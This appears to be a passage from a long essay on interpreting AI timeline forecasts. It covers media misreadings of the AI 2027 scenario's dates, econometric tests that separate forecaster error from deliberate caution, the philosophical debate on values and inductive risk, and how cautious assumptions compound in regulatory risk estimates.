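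The dated record supports him. He had given 2027 as his median more than a year before drafting began, and had based a personal financial decision on it. AI Futures Project also argues for precaution, but as a separate point. It says it believed in April 2025, and still believes, that the world should prepare for AGI and superintelligence because both might come soon, and that nobody can confidently predict the year.

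### Three errors in the press

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario got a bigger response than he expected, at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. He thought the title was one reason people concentrated on the date, which they did more than the team had anticipated. Some readers fixed on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. He was still glad that many people had come to take an early arrival more seriously.

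Then, in December 2025, AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several news outlets reported that the authors had postponed their prediction. The group listed the errors in these reports. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had once been confident that some AI milestone would arrive in 2027.

Some newspapers made a subtler mistake by comparing different statistics. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the scenario's date, which was a mode, with the new model's result when every setting was at its median. That result is not a mode, and it can also differ considerably from the model's median date over many runs with varied settings. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

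The agency could produce the same kind of news without changing its forecast. If it published a story set 3.6 years from now, at its mode, and later mentioned its median of 8 years, a journalist could report that it had pushed back the system's arrival by more than four years. Kokotajlo did change his forecast for AGI, but by less than the roughly three and a half years between his old mode and his new median. His median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his mode moved only from 2027 to around 2028 or 2029.

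The model's website showed results based on Lifland's settings by default. The same four newspapers also misattributed these results to Kokotajlo, the better known of the two forecasters, whose median for AGI was about four years earlier.

The group had labeled the default settings as Lifland's, but switched them to Kokotajlo's to prevent further confusion. It also added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, and published the medians and modes and the history of both men's forecasts. It called the mixed comparison "wrong, but tricky" and accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently.

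One critic feared that an uneventful 2028 would discredit everyone concerned with AI safety. Lifland called this a very reasonable worry and said the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at the start, or taken the time to move the story to a later year. The team had expected far fewer readers, so they had thought more about attracting an audience than about what a very large one might misunderstand.

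The critic doubted that more disclaimers would have helped. He thought the scenario already had enough, but that its precise story, long appendices and academic appearance made the authors seem more confident than they were. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too sure of it. The newspapers' errors partly support the critic's view, since several articles implied confidence in 2027 despite the warnings. But readers can't tell from a warning about uncertainty whether 2027 is a mode or a median, or whose it is, so clearer labels might well have prevented the other two errors.

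### Why early dates get more attention

People have also treated 2028 as a deadline for the whole field. A LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that the forum's members pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the world still felt basically the same in 2028. Its author suspected that the sense of approaching catastrophe had emotional causes, and predicted that people would by then say timelines were a little longer but AGI was still just around the corner.

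Several people objected to the year 2028. One said that most of his acquaintances with reasonably short timelines thought the most likely period was something like 2032 to 2037, and that 2028 made no sense as a test according to about 80% of the predictions on record. The post's author replied that he hadn't known this, since almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years. He had assumed that the dates people talked about most were the ones they thought most likely.

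Another participant explained how an outsider could get that impression. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, another forecast of rapid AI progress, had reached many more ordinary readers than other predictions. Each had its own website, and *AI 2027* also had animated charts, a well-known writer among its authors and a video about it. Surprising predictions also spread more easily on social media.

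The person who had objected to 2028 agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He thought the bias was somewhat justified, because only an early arrival requires people to act now. But he expected the public to conclude that experts had confidently predicted an early date, leading to conflict and recriminations when the date passed.

People may also find small probabilities hard to use. The post argued that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as if it either won't happen or certainly will. Publicizing an unlikely but serious early scenario might therefore move them from dismissing it to treating it as certain. Readers could then mistake a hedge for a forecast even when the probability was stated correctly.

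A further reply separated the strategic argument from the bias. Even if it makes sense to give early dates extra attention, they get it because they spread well, and there is no reason to expect this to produce anything close to the right amount. The reply recommended first removing the effect of popularity completely, and then deciding how much extra weight early dates deserve.

The agency's numbers show why the order matters. Suppose 100 people publish scenarios whose dates match its forecast, so that 20 place the system's arrival within 3.75 years and 80 place it later. If each early scenario attracts four times as many readers as a later one, the two groups will have the same number of readers (20 × 4 = 80). An official who judges by what people read will put the chance of early arrival at 50%, as she would if she mistook 3.75 years for the median. If she then doubles the weight on early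 work because of its leverage, she will give it two-thirds of the budget.

Following the advice, she would first divide the early readership by four, which brings the chance of early arrival back to 20%. With twofold leverage, early work would then get a third of the budget. If she skipped both steps and used the popularity of early scenarios as her hedge, she would spend half the money on early work because half the readership goes to it. With logarithmic returns, that split would be right only if early work had a leverage of four, and nobody has argued for that figure.

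Donors can each give early AI arrival the right weight in their own budgets and still spend badly as a group if they don't notice that the others are doing the same. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* quoted an earlier argument that even a completely correct consensus can lead to bad spending. If everyone agrees that projects which help within ten years are the most important, and each donor funds only the top few items on the list, those projects will get too much money and projects that need 30 years will get none.

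The participant who had defended the early bias accepted much of the criticism. He wasn't sure the bias was good strategy, thought later dates deserved more coverage, and offered to work with anyone who wanted to write something like *AI 2027* about a slower path. The AI Futures Project has since released a scenario called *AI 2040*. Lifland had told AXRP that the group's next scenario would be partly a recommendation, showing the American government acting as the group hoped it would, and that AGI would by default arrive in roughly 2030. Readers who take 2040 for the group's median will probably err in the other direction, by placing it too late.

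## Whether a forecaster's record can reveal error or caution

Journalists who misread *AI 2027* could have asked its writers what kind of date 2027 was, but whoever made an older forecast may no longer be available. Suppose the agency finds a list on which its forecasters gave a single date for each of 12 AI milestones, without saying whether the dates were medians. All 12 dates have passed, and AI reached nine of the milestones before their forecast dates.

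Ruth thinks the forecasters made a mistake. If their dates were medians and the true waits were half as long as they thought, about 78% of the milestones, or roughly nine of 12, should have come early, assuming the usual spread of 0.9. But the forecasters may have chosen late dates on purpose. By the quantile rule, someone who thinks that naming a date too early is three times as bad as naming one too late should give the date by which arrival has a 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% chance, and 75% of 12 milestones is also nine.

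Most arrivals can also come early without any mistake or caution by the forecaster. If a forecaster reported the mean of a distribution like the agency's, about 67% of arrivals, or eight of 12, would come early, because the long tail puts the mean well after the median.

Whether the forecasters are cautious or mistaken matters when the agency asks them for a median. Suppose the same forecasters now say "eight years", again without saying which percentile they mean. If 75% of arrivals come before the forecast date, the true median is about 4.4 years away in either case. But when asked for a median, cautious forecasters will answer 4.4 years, while mistaken ones will repeat eight. If the agency took the cautious forecasters' answer for another mistake and shortened it in the same proportion, it would get 2.4 years.

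### How little 12 milestones can show

If all the dates were sound medians, nine or more early arrivals would still happen about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying share of early arrivals is about 43% to 95%. The forecasters could therefore mind dates that are too early anywhere from slightly less than dates that are too late to about 17 times as much.

Even this interval is too narrow if the milestones are related. One advance in training methods might bring forward a mathematics result, a coding result and a science result. If the 12 milestones formed four groups of three, and those in each group always arrived early or late together, the agency would have four independent results, three of them early. The interval for three out of four runs from 19% to 99%.

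A longer list of milestones would make it easier to rule out luck. If 15 out of 20 independent milestones arrived early, the interval would just exclude 50%, so the agency could conclude that the dates were probably not sound medians. It still would not know whether the forecasters had chosen late dates deliberately.

### Working backward to the forecaster's losses

Economists long tested whether forecasts were rational by assuming a loss function, usually squared error, and checking whether the forecasters had made the best use of what they knew. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, instead asked which loss function, from a family of them, would make the observed forecasts rational.

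Let e be the actual arrival date minus the forecast date, so that e is negative when AI arrives early. The loss is

[α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|^p,

where 1(e < 0) equals 1 if AI arrives early and 0 if it doesn't. The asymmetry parameter α lies between 0 and 1. Late arrivals, for which the forecast date was too early, have a weight of α, and early arrivals have a weight of 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the two errors are equally bad, and at α = 0.75 naming a date too early is three times as bad. The analyst chooses the exponent p, which is 1 for linear loss and 2 for squared loss, and then estimates α.

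As with the planning date, the slope of the expected loss is zero at the best forecast date. This gives the condition that identifies α:

expected value of v × [1(e < 0) − α] × |e|^(p − 1) = 0.

Here v is any piece of information the forecaster had when making the forecast. In the simplest case v is the number 1, and with linear loss α is then the share of milestones that came early, 9/12 = 0.75.

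With squared loss, α is the early arrivals' share of the total error, measured in years. Suppose nine milestones each came one year early and three each came three years late. The errors add up to nine years in each direction, so α = 9/18 = 0.5. From the same list, the agency would infer marked caution if it assumed linear loss, but none if it assumed squared loss.

More data would not fully solve this problem. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, point out that many different loss functions lead to the same forecast. Squared error makes the mean the best forecast, for example, but so does any loss of the form

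φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x) × (y − x),

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is any smooth, strictly convex function. (Squared error is the case φ(y) = y².) An analyst who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot tell these losses apart.

Schmidt and his co-authors therefore estimate which statistic the forecaster reported, such as a 75% quantile, and don't try to estimate the loss function. The agency might learn that its forecasters' dates were 75% quantiles, but not whether the forecasters measured their errors in years or in ratios. Even the statistic can be ambiguous. In one of the simulations, where every distribution was a bell curve, the same forecasts were both 40% quantiles and 35% expectiles.

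### Why the test needs a second piece of information

With v = 1 alone, some value of α will fit almost any record. If 11 of 12 milestones had come early, the agency could set α at 0.92 and call the forecasters very cautious. To test for mistakes, the agency needs other information that the forecasters had at the time.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) explain in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that each piece of information gives its own estimate of α. If the forecasters used all the information well and had one steady preference, the estimates should differ only by chance. If no single α roughly fits them all, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the forecasters were rational.

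For example, the agency could check which forecasts its forecasters made just after AI had reached an earlier milestone sooner than they expected. Suppose six of the 12 forecasts followed such a surprise, and the milestones they predicted all came early, compared with three of the other six. Forecasters who always gave the 75% date would expect four or five early arrivals in each group. Here α would have to be 1 after a surprise and 0.5 otherwise, which suggests that the forecasters had failed to learn from the surprises.

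Twelve milestones are also too few for this. With nine early arrivals, chance alone would produce a split this uneven between the two groups about 18% of the time, and this is the most uneven split possible. With 48 independent milestones and the same proportions, the probability would be less than one in 10,000.

A clear difference between the groups could also arise if the forecasters were more cautious after a surprise, perhaps because they didn't want to seem carried away by it. Schmidt and colleagues allow for this by letting the reported quantile depend on circumstances. But the more freely an analyst lets caution vary, the harder it is to find a record that caution could not explain.

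### Caution that would make AI forecasts late

Omar's kind of caution cannot explain the agency's list. His planning dates would be too early if he listed them as forecasts. With a cost ratio of four, he would list the dates by which he gave AI a 20% chance of reaching each milestone. If his forecasts were sound, AI would be expected to beat only two or three of 12 such dates. If the milestones were also independent, the chance that AI would beat nine or more would be about 1 in 16,000.

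The same reasoning applies to the real forecasts that placed AI milestones too late. Precaution against early arrival would have moved those dates earlier. If caution made them late, the forecasters must have been afraid of naming too early a date, perhaps because they didn't want to look alarmist.

Elliott and colleagues describe economic models in which business analysts mainly want clients to think highly of their ability, so their forecasts need not reflect what they privately know. This makes it reasonable to suspect that AI forecasters feared looking alarmist, but it isn't evidence that they did. Todd, at least, attributed many of his own misses to misjudging trends, which is ordinary error.

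Such a fear would be dangerous for the agency. Suppose its forecasters' true median was eight years, but they reported their 75% date, which is 14.7 years away. Omar, taking this for the median, would calculate a 20% date of 6.9 years. The forecasters would actually believe the system had a 43% chance of arriving before then, about twice the chance he meant to accept.

Error and caution can also cancel out. If Ruth is right that the true waits are half as long as the forecasters believe, and the forecasters report Omar's 22% dates, half of all milestones will arrive before the reported dates, and the record will look like that of a forecaster who gives perfect medians. Elliott and colleagues found the same weakness in the standard tests of economic forecasts. With a sufficiently lopsided loss function, a bias of 3.5 standard errors could go virtually unnoticed. With a strongly lopsided one,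 a fully rational forecaster could have a 90% chance of failing the test.

### What economic forecasts have revealed

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected American forecasters' predictions every quarter since 1968, provides much longer records. Elliott and colleagues studied 108 participants who had each answered for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them had, on average, predicted too little growth in output.

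When the researchers assumed that errors in both directions were equally bad, they rejected rationality at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on which information the tests used. When they allowed one direction to be worse, rejections mostly fell to about the number expected by chance. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, predicting too much growth is one and a half times as bad as predicting too little, which is plausible for someone advising a company on how much stock to hold. An estimate close to zero would have made caution a much less plausible explanation.

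A second survey recorded where its forecasters worked. Elliott and colleagues tested the joint assumption that a forecaster was rational and treated errors in either direction as equally bad. They rejected it for none of six academics, one of 12 industry economists and six of 15 bank economists. This fits the idea that employers and clients give forecasters reasons to err in one direction, but the groups are tiny. They also warn that their test could easily miss real mistakes in records this short.

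Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, reexamined the Survey of Professional Forecasters with data up to 2019. They used the average forecast instead of individual forecasts, and applied a method for discarding information that was invalid or added nothing to the test. They assumed squared loss, so their α is not a quantile.

| Growth in | Estimated α | Cost of predicting too much, relative to too little | Rationality, at the 5% level |
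|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.53 | 0.9 | Not rejected |
| Prices | 0.50 | 1.0 | Not rejected |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.4 | Rejected |
| Housing investment | 0.35 | 1.9 | Not rejected |

The estimates for output and prices are consistent with forecasters treating overprediction and underprediction as equally bad. For consumption, even assuming a large asymmetry did not make the forecasts look rational, so caution is at best part of the explanation. The investment result depends heavily on the method. When Lee and Wang kept all the information they had collected, α was 0.55, and the apparent caution disappeared. Since results from about 150 quarters of data can vary this much, the agency should not expect to learn much from 12 milestones.

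Forecasts from the US Federal Reserve raise a further difficulty, because the direction of their errors has changed. In *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, Capistrán (2008) found that they were too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and then too high until 1998. He attributed this to a change in what the Federal Reserve feared. He estimated that it was more averse to inflation below its target before Volcker's appointment, and to inflation above its target afterwards. That is plausible, since Volcker is famous for fighting inflation, but a preference that reverses when the errors reverse needs some support from outside the record, such as minutes or speeches.

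Schmidt and colleagues examined the Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth for 176 quarters between 1969 and 2012. Forecasts made at the end of the preceding quarter were consistent with a constant quantile of 59%, slightly above the median. Forecasts made in the middle of that quarter did not fit any constant quantile well. Their estimated quantile rose with predicted growth, from about 46% at zero growth to 67% at 5%, so the Federal Reserve tended to overstate growth when it expected a boom. The results for expected recessions were inconclusive.

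They found a similar pattern in six years of daily rainfall forecasts for London from the European weather center's computer model. They treated the forecasts as expectiles, for which a level of 0.5 is the mean. The level rose from about 0.42 when the model predicted one millimeter of rain to 0.70 when it predicted ten, so the model exaggerated heavy rain. The model has no reputation to protect, but the experts who tune it might prefer to overstate a storm, or they might have tuned it imperfectly. The rainfall record is not enough to determine which.

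### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasters' errors can also fall mostly on one side even if their beliefs aren't mistaken and they mind overestimates and underestimates equally. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) shows how this can happen when a policymaker acts on a forecast and so changes the outcome being forecast.

In their model, a central bank's forecaster knows where inflation would go if the bank did nothing. The bank reacts to the forecast by moving inflation part of the way toward its target, and the forecaster knows only roughly how strong that reaction will be. Given how the bank interprets forecasts, a prediction further from the target provokes a larger reaction, which makes inflation harder to predict. The forecaster can therefore reduce the expected squared error by moving the forecast toward the target, but this introduces a systematic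 error.

When the bank understands what the forecaster is doing, the average error, measured as actual inflation minus forecast inflation, is

½ × [1 − √(1 − 4τ²)] × (inflation without action − target),

where τ² is the variance of the bank's reaction strength and can be at most ¼. Suppose inflation would be 5% without action, the target is 2%, the bank closes half the gap on average, and τ² is 0.16. Expected inflation is then 3.5%, but the best forecast is 2.9%, which is 0.6 points too low. If inflation were heading below the target, the forecast would be too high.

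The one-sided error arises only if the bank reacts to the forecast and the forecaster is uncertain how it will react. If the forecaster could predict the reaction perfectly, τ² would be zero and the error would disappear. If the bank ignored the forecast, uncertainty about its policy would make the errors larger but not one-sided.

In the model, errors can change direction, as the Federal Reserve's inflation errors did, without any change in anyone's preferences. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that this is the only explanation, but they warn that feedback can make tests of rationality and estimates of a forecaster's loss function misleading.

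A forecast could delay or hasten the arrival of AI. If a government believed a forecast that a system was four years away, it might restrict development, so that the system took seven. The forecast would then look too early, even if it would have been right without the restrictions. A forecast of rapid progress might instead attract investment and bring the system sooner. Either effect could make a forecast wrong without the subtle strategy in the model, if the forecaster failed to allow for the response.

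Few governments act on forecasts of test scores, so feedback is probably a minor problem there. It matters more for the agency's question about replacing remote workers. The agency could ask for separate forecasts with and without new restrictions, but it could check only the forecast whose condition came true.

### Asking for the whole distribution

The agency can avoid much of this inference by asking future forecasters for a full distribution as well as a single date. It could then see where the date falls in the distribution. If a forecaster's "eight years" is her 75% date, she has not reported her median, but the agency can read it off the distribution without waiting for any milestone.

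Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared forecasters' single figures with their probability distributions in the American survey, which asks for both. Forecasters differed in how they summarized their distributions, and their single figures tended to be more optimistic than the middle of their own distributions. Those who gave a more optimistic figure in one survey tended to do so again in later ones.

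This is hard to reconcile with the theory that forecasters understated output growth out of caution. Such caution should have put their single figures below the middle of their distributions, not on the more optimistic side. The comparison is rough because the two papers examined different sets of forecasts, but it suggests that at least some of the low forecasts of growth reflected what the forecasters believed.

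Engelberg and colleagues conclude that such surveys should stop asking for single figures. The agency has a reason to keep asking each forecaster for a single date, because the gap between that date and her probability distribution shows how she chose it, but the agency should not use the date as its forecast.

Once milestones have resolved, the agency can check the distributions at several points. The next table compares an accurate forecaster with one whose predicted waits are all twice as long as they should be.

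| Date in the forecaster's distribution | Milestones reached by then if the forecaster is accurate | If the true waits are half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 20% date | 20% | 47% |
| 50% date | 50% | 78% |
| 80% date | 80% | 95% |

A forecaster with accurate beliefs and a cautious headline date would match the middle column, even if AI beat nine of her 12 headline dates. A mistaken forecaster would be closer to the right-hand column.

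This works only if forecasters report their distributions honestly, so the agency should grade the distributions with a proper score. It can do so even if it wants to penalize late forecasts more than early ones. Iacopini and colleagues built a score for full distributions with an adjustable asymmetry by applying a Brier-type score for yes-or-no events at every threshold. They proved that it remains proper however unequal the penalties are.

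A proper score does not remove the fear of looking alarmist, and the penalty for shading a forecast can be small. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of arrival within five years, but says 15%, worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.21 to about 0.23. She might accept that to avoid ridicule. Withholding her name could help, but the effect may be limited. The American survey publishes its answers anonymously, yet Elliott and colleagues think it plausible that participants submit the same forecasts they give their clients.

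The agency would have learned more from its old list of single dates if it had asked for medians. Nobody could then have defended the nine early arrivals out of 12 by saying that the forecasters had deliberately chosen dates by which they thought each milestone was 75% likely to arrive. The agency would still have to consider luck, related milestones and feedback, but it could ask the forecasters why they had not followed the instructions, or what they had got wrong.

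## Whether probabilities can be kept free of the stakes

The agency's forecasters estimate how likely each arrival date is, and its planners separately decide how much an early arrival would matter. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can keep these two jobs apart. Their debate is about inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. If those who say experts can't are right, every forecast partly reflects the forecaster's fears, and Omar can't get a neutral 30% to combine with his cost ratio.

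### Accepting a claim or giving it a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that it is probable enough, and that threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asked how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgments within their scientific work, not only when they choose what to study.

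The agency's forecasters would have this problem if they had to say yes or no to "the AI system will arrive within five years". They give it a 30% chance. With a cost ratio of four, the agency should have safeguards ready once the chance passes 20%, so a yes would serve it best. The college that trains remote office workers should keep its course open until the chance reaches 80%, so it would be better off with a no. Forecasters who could give only one answer would have to decide whether a mistake would be worse for the agency or the college.

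Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this difficulty to attack Rudner's premise. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects that hypothesis therefore can't serve both the doctor and the vet. The strictest standard that anyone might need would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should provide probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and that each user should combine these probabilities with the stakes in their own case.

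Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and so has still judged some evidence to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal.

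A proper scoring rule gives the agency's forecasters a better answer. Suppose one of them thinks the chance of arrival within five years is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Her overall probability is the average, 30%. Like Omar, she expects her best Brier score from reporting the probability she believes, and she expects the same score as if she were certain that the chance was exactly 30%. She doesn't have to decide whether 30% is well enough supported to accept, or how bad a late start would be. Rudner's objection therefore fails for the last step of a forecast, turning a belief into a number, though it may still apply to how she formed the belief.

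Jeffrey also considered a rule for people who have no probabilities to work with. The rule, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose greatest possible risk is smallest. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, this leads to the same choice as starting from the least favorable probabilities and minimizing the expected loss. An extremely cautious person can therefore make the same choices as a pessimistic one. Jeffrey accepted that such caution is sometimes wise, but he objected to it as a general rule because it assumes that people's likes and dislikes affect what happens in nature. The same objection applies to anyone who raises the probability of early arrival because early arrival would be dangerous, since fearing it doesn't make it more likely.

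### Judgments that come before the number

Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also take inductive risks in the earlier steps of research, whenever they choose a method, classify data or interpret results. The officials who use their work never see many of these choices. Her examples came from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

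Researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals to count as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms, which impose needless costs on industry, but it misses more real harms, which leaves the public with too little protection. Only a better study can reduce both errors, and one with just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

The data may also be ambiguous. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each examination produced different tumor counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review. Experimenters usually guard against bias by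 hiding which animals received the chemical, but that was impossible here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

Finally, the researchers disagreed about what happens at low doses. Some thought dioxin was harmless below a certain threshold, while others thought the risk shrank with the dose but never reached zero. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries, such as the United States, that did not. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, but with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected an increase of one percentage point.

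Douglas thinks that scientists who face such choices must consider which error would do more harm. She agrees that wanting a claim to be true is no evidence for it, and thinks values should affect only how much risk of each error a scientist accepts.

Jeffrey's argument about the vaccine applies to these choices too. A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer, to protect the public, misleads an official who wants a best estimate. An official who adds his own margin of safety to her count will be allowing for the same risk twice. She could instead give each slide a probability of showing cancer. Ten slides at 40% each would add four to the expected number of tumors, whichever error she feared more. But a study involves hundreds of small choices, and nobody has time to put a probability on all of them, so Douglas is right that some will remain hidden in the result.

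*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) recommends that scientists make weaker claims. They can report a range, show the results under each model and each standard of significance, or say only that an outcome is possible given what they know. Betz thinks they can weaken any uncertain claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which officials rightly take for granted. He cites the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the highest level, authors give a full probability distribution. At lower levels they may give only an order of magnitude, and at the lowest they say that they understand the process poorly.

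Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so somebody must judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replied that if claims are weak enough, no practically important doubt remains. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* counters that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims and so does not escape the problem. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

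The agency could create this problem with a badly designed questionnaire. Suppose the choices were "unlikely", for any chance below a third, and "about as likely as not", for a third to two-thirds. A forecaster whose estimate wavered around a third would have to consider which label would do more harm if it was wrong. She wouldn't have to do this if the agency let her write in a number.

Betz's method can also produce claims that are too vague to plan with. "The system could arrive within five years" is a very secure claim, but the agency can't calculate a planning date from it. "The chance is between 20% and 45%" is more useful. The agency could use that range to decide to hire a standby contractor who charged 15% of the loss he would prevent and to refuse one who charged 50%, but not to decide about one who charged 35%. Whoever gives the range must also decide how sure to be that it contains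 the right figure, which is Rudner's problem again. A forecaster who gives her single best probability avoids that choice. Jeffrey's reply is therefore better for questions on which forecasters can give a meaningful number, and Betz's is better for questions on which they would be making one up.

### Where judgment remains in an AI forecast

Somebody has to define the milestone, because the agency is waiting for a system that can replace "nearly all" remote workers, which could mean 90% of them or 99%. If Omar thinks the danger begins at 90%, he has a good reason to ask about that figure. His values then determine which milestone he asks about, but not the probability of reaching it.

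The new question has a different answer, though. If the agency's forecast was for 99%, and reaching 90% would take three-quarters as long, the median would fall from 8 years to 6, and the chance of arrival within five years would rise from 30% to 42%. Giving Ruth's track record half weight produced the same figures. Here nobody has found an error in the forecast, but an official who didn't know the definition had changed could easily think someone had.

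The choice of model leaves more room for fear to affect the answer. AI forecasters, like the dioxin researchers, can often defend several models. Suppose one model gives a 30% chance of arrival within five years and another gives 60%. A forecaster who may use only one might pick the second because it seems the safer mistake. If she can combine them, and thinks the first is twice as likely to be right, she should report

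2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 60% = 40%.

This calculation does not depend on the stakes. But she may have little evidence for the weights, and if she is worried about early arrival, she might persuade herself that the models deserve equal weight and report 45%, and nobody could show that she was wrong. She would be less tempted if she chose the weights before seeing each model's prediction.

The stakes should affect how long forecasters keep gathering evidence. Take the contractor who charges 35% of the loss he would prevent. With a 30% chance of arrival, the agency refuses him and expects to lose 30% of the possible loss. Suppose a month of research would reveal whether the chance is really 20% or 40%, which seem equally likely. The agency would refuse him at 20% and hire him at 40%, at an average cost of (20% + 35%) / 2 = 27.5% of the possible loss. The research is therefore worth 2.5% of the possible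 loss, which is $2.5 million if the loss would be $100 million, but only $250 if it would be $10,000. High stakes justify doing the research, but they give no reason to expect it to raise the probability.

The stakes will distort the forecast if they affect which results the forecaster checks. Suppose her model is equally likely to give a date two years too early or two years too late, and checking always reveals the error. She worries more about dates that are too late, so she checks only the late ones. Half her forecasts will then be right and half will be two years too early. On average they will be a year too early, even though every correction was sound.

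### Caution inside health estimates

Such distortions can creep in while everyone is trying to keep them out. American health regulators put caution into their estimates on purpose.

They did so despite a well-known recommendation to keep facts and policy apart. The first recommendation of the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often known as the Red Book, was that regulators should maintain a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means using the available facts to work out how a hazard affects people's health. Risk management means weighing those effects against costs, engineering and politics, and choosing what to do. Ruth's dispute with the forecasters belongs to risk assessment, and Omar's choice of a planning date belongs to risk management.

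According to Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the EPA's guidelines for cancer called for a "plausible upper bound" on each risk rather than a best estimate, and the officials who decided what to regulate usually saw only that figure. To produce it, assessors made one cautious assumption after another. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. When they estimated the greatest risk to any individual, they assumed that somebody spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. They used results from the most sensitive animals and counted benign tumors along with malignant ones. To convert doses from mice to people, they scaled by surface area instead of weight, which made the risk about 13 times as high.

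Modest exaggerations compound when assessors multiply estimates together. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, they overstate the expected risk by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

High percentiles also combine into a more extreme one. Consider a risk that is the product of three independent factors, each lognormal with the same spread s on the logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645 × s above its median on that scale. An assessor who uses all three 95th percentiles therefore puts the product 3 × 1.645 × s = 4.935 × s above its median. But the three factors are unlikely all to be high at once, so the spread of the product is only √3 × s, or 1.732 × s. The estimate is

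4.935 / 1.732 = 2.85

standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The assessor may have meant to accept a 5% chance of underestimating the risk, but has accepted only about 0.2%.

| Percentile used for each of the three factors | Resulting percentile of the product |
|---|---|
| 50th | 50th |
| 80th | 93rd |
| 90th | 98.7th |
| 95th | 99.8th |

If the 95th percentile of each factor is five times its median, the assessor's estimate is 125 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the risk is only about 16 times the median.

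The agency's forecasters could make the same mistake. They might estimate the wait for the AI system by multiplying the amount of progress still needed, the time each unit of progress takes, and an allowance for delays. Suppose the three factors are independent and equally uncertain, and together give the usual median of 8 years and spread of 0.9. To find the cautious 20% date, the forecasters might set each factor at its 20th percentile. They would get 2.2 years instead of 3.75, and the chance of arrival by then is about 7%. An agency working from the real forecast would choose that date only if it thought being late was about 13 times as bad as being early.

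### How padding distorts priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint was that regulators exaggerate some risks more than others, which can distort the ranking of risks in a way that equal exaggeration would not. In their example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators may restrict the wrong one. The agency would make a similar mistake if it compared a cautious date for AI with a best estimate for the next pandemic when dividing money between them.

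Cautious assumptions tend to inflate uncertain risks the most, because uncertainty leaves more room for them. When the EPA decided in 1985 to reduce the lead in gasoline, critics warned that this might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. Assessors had estimated benzene's risk from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times as much of it as the public, and had assumed that the risk fell in proportion to the dose. For lead, they counted only harms that studies had found at or near current exposures. They left women out of the estimate for heart disease and strokes because the evidence for women was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore made benzene look worse relative to lead than it was. This bias did no damage, because even the inflated estimate for benzene at service stations was under four cancers a year, while reducing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths. Further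 analysis suggested that the change would reduce benzene overall.

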